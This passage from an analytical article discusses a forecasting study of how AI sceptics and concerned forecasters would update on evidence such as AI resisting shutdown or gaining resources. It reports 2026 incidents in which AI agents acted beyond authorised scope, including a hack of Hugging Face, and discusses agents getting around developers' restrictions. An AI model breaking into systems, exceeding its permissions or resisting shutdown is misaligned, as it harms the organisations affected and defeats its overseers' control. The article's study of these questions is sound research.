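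The tenfold rise in the sceptics' estimate is less secure than it looks, because they gave a lower figure when they answered another version of the question. They spent about an hour on the version above and said a positive finding would raise their risk estimate to 1%. They spent about ten minutes on the other version, which had slightly different wording, and said 0.25%. In both versions, they gave the finding about a 1% chance. They agreed that the finding would be bad news, but their answers on how much it would raise the risk were not stable.

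Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. James doubted that it would lead to disaster, because the abilities might be very weak and people would probably respond with better safeguards. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would make them slightly less worried, since it would show that evaluators could catch the danger in time.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations also affect how they picture such events. Someone who considers AI dangerous may hear that an AI resisted being shut down and imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a case that only technically meets the definition. The two may therefore agree on the wording in advance and still disagree about whether the event was alarming.

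Sceptics could also discount laboratory demonstrations. The researchers asked about the publication of at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing subgoals such as gaining resources, the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant would both have regarded this as uninformative. One sceptic said it would just mean people wouldn't trust AI to act as an agent. That expectation looks doubtful now that companies have given AI agents a great deal of freedom to act.

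### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. The most relevant is the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is the kind of evidence the sceptics had said they wanted, a real event rather than a theoretical argument.

However, a single incident can't meet the crux, which requires an evaluating organisation to conclude that the best AI models can acquire resources, plan to replicate and resist shutdown. This incident may show some ability to acquire resources, if the agents gained access that they could use to keep running. But it doesn't show the other two abilities, because breaking into a company's systems is different from planning to replicate, and agents can escape from a test environment without resisting an attempt to shut them down.

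METR's time-horizon results don't settle the question either, even though METR is the organisation named in the crux. An AI that can complete long software tasks is probably closer to being able to copy itself across rented computers, which also takes many steps. But the tests don't measure whether it can avoid being shut down. The crux is best treated as still open in October 2026, four years before the deadline.

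The incidents come closer to meeting the conditions of the question about disabling an AI after it seeks power. The AI must have cost at least $10 million to develop, and qualifying behaviour includes carrying out cyberattacks autonomously and getting around its developers' attempts to restrict it. The Hugging Face hack plausibly fits that description. It counts only if the agents were acting autonomously in the sense intended and stopping them amounts to trying to "disable or destroy" the system. Even if it does count, the median sceptic would raise their risk estimate only to 0.2%.

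An open crux can still affect someone's estimate if the finding becomes more likely. Suppose that the incidents persuade a typical sceptic to raise the chance of a positive finding by 2030 from 1% to 20%. Using the sceptics' figures from the hour-long version:

new risk = (0.20 × 1%) + (0.80 × 0.10%) = 0.28%

That would be more than double the 0.11% that the same calculation gives with a 1% chance of a positive finding, but still far below the concerned group's 20%. The 20% chance of a positive finding is only an illustration, but it shows that a sceptic could respond to the incidents exactly as promised and remain a sceptic.

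### Have any sceptics changed their minds?

The 2023 participants are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether the events of 2026 have changed their estimates. Among the public sceptics, LeCun treated the Hugging Face hack as an engineering failure and still wasn't worried about extinction, and in September Marcus still rejected Coxon's five-year forecast.

The expert panel gives some evidence about superforecasters as a group, though not about the individuals in the collaboration. In 2025 and 2026, its members forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. In the nine months between surveys, the most common view among superforecasters changed from AI mattering about as much as credit cards to AI mattering about as much as electricity.

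Most superforecasters were still optimistic, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 69.8% of them expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Someone with that view can still think there is a small chance of catastrophe, so we can't infer their risk estimates from these answers. But the answers do show that people can decide AI will be much more important than they thought without expecting it to do harm.

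The 2023 participants' other forecasts for 2030 will allow a better comparison of the two sides. The groups nearly agreed about AI's coding ability, with the sceptics at 70% and the concerned participants at 65%, so the result will do little to show which group forecasts better. They disagreed much more about whether the United States would require testing of AI systems before deployment, to which the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance and the median sceptic 10%. One group will have been badly wrong about that, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far we should then trust the other group's forecasts for 2100.
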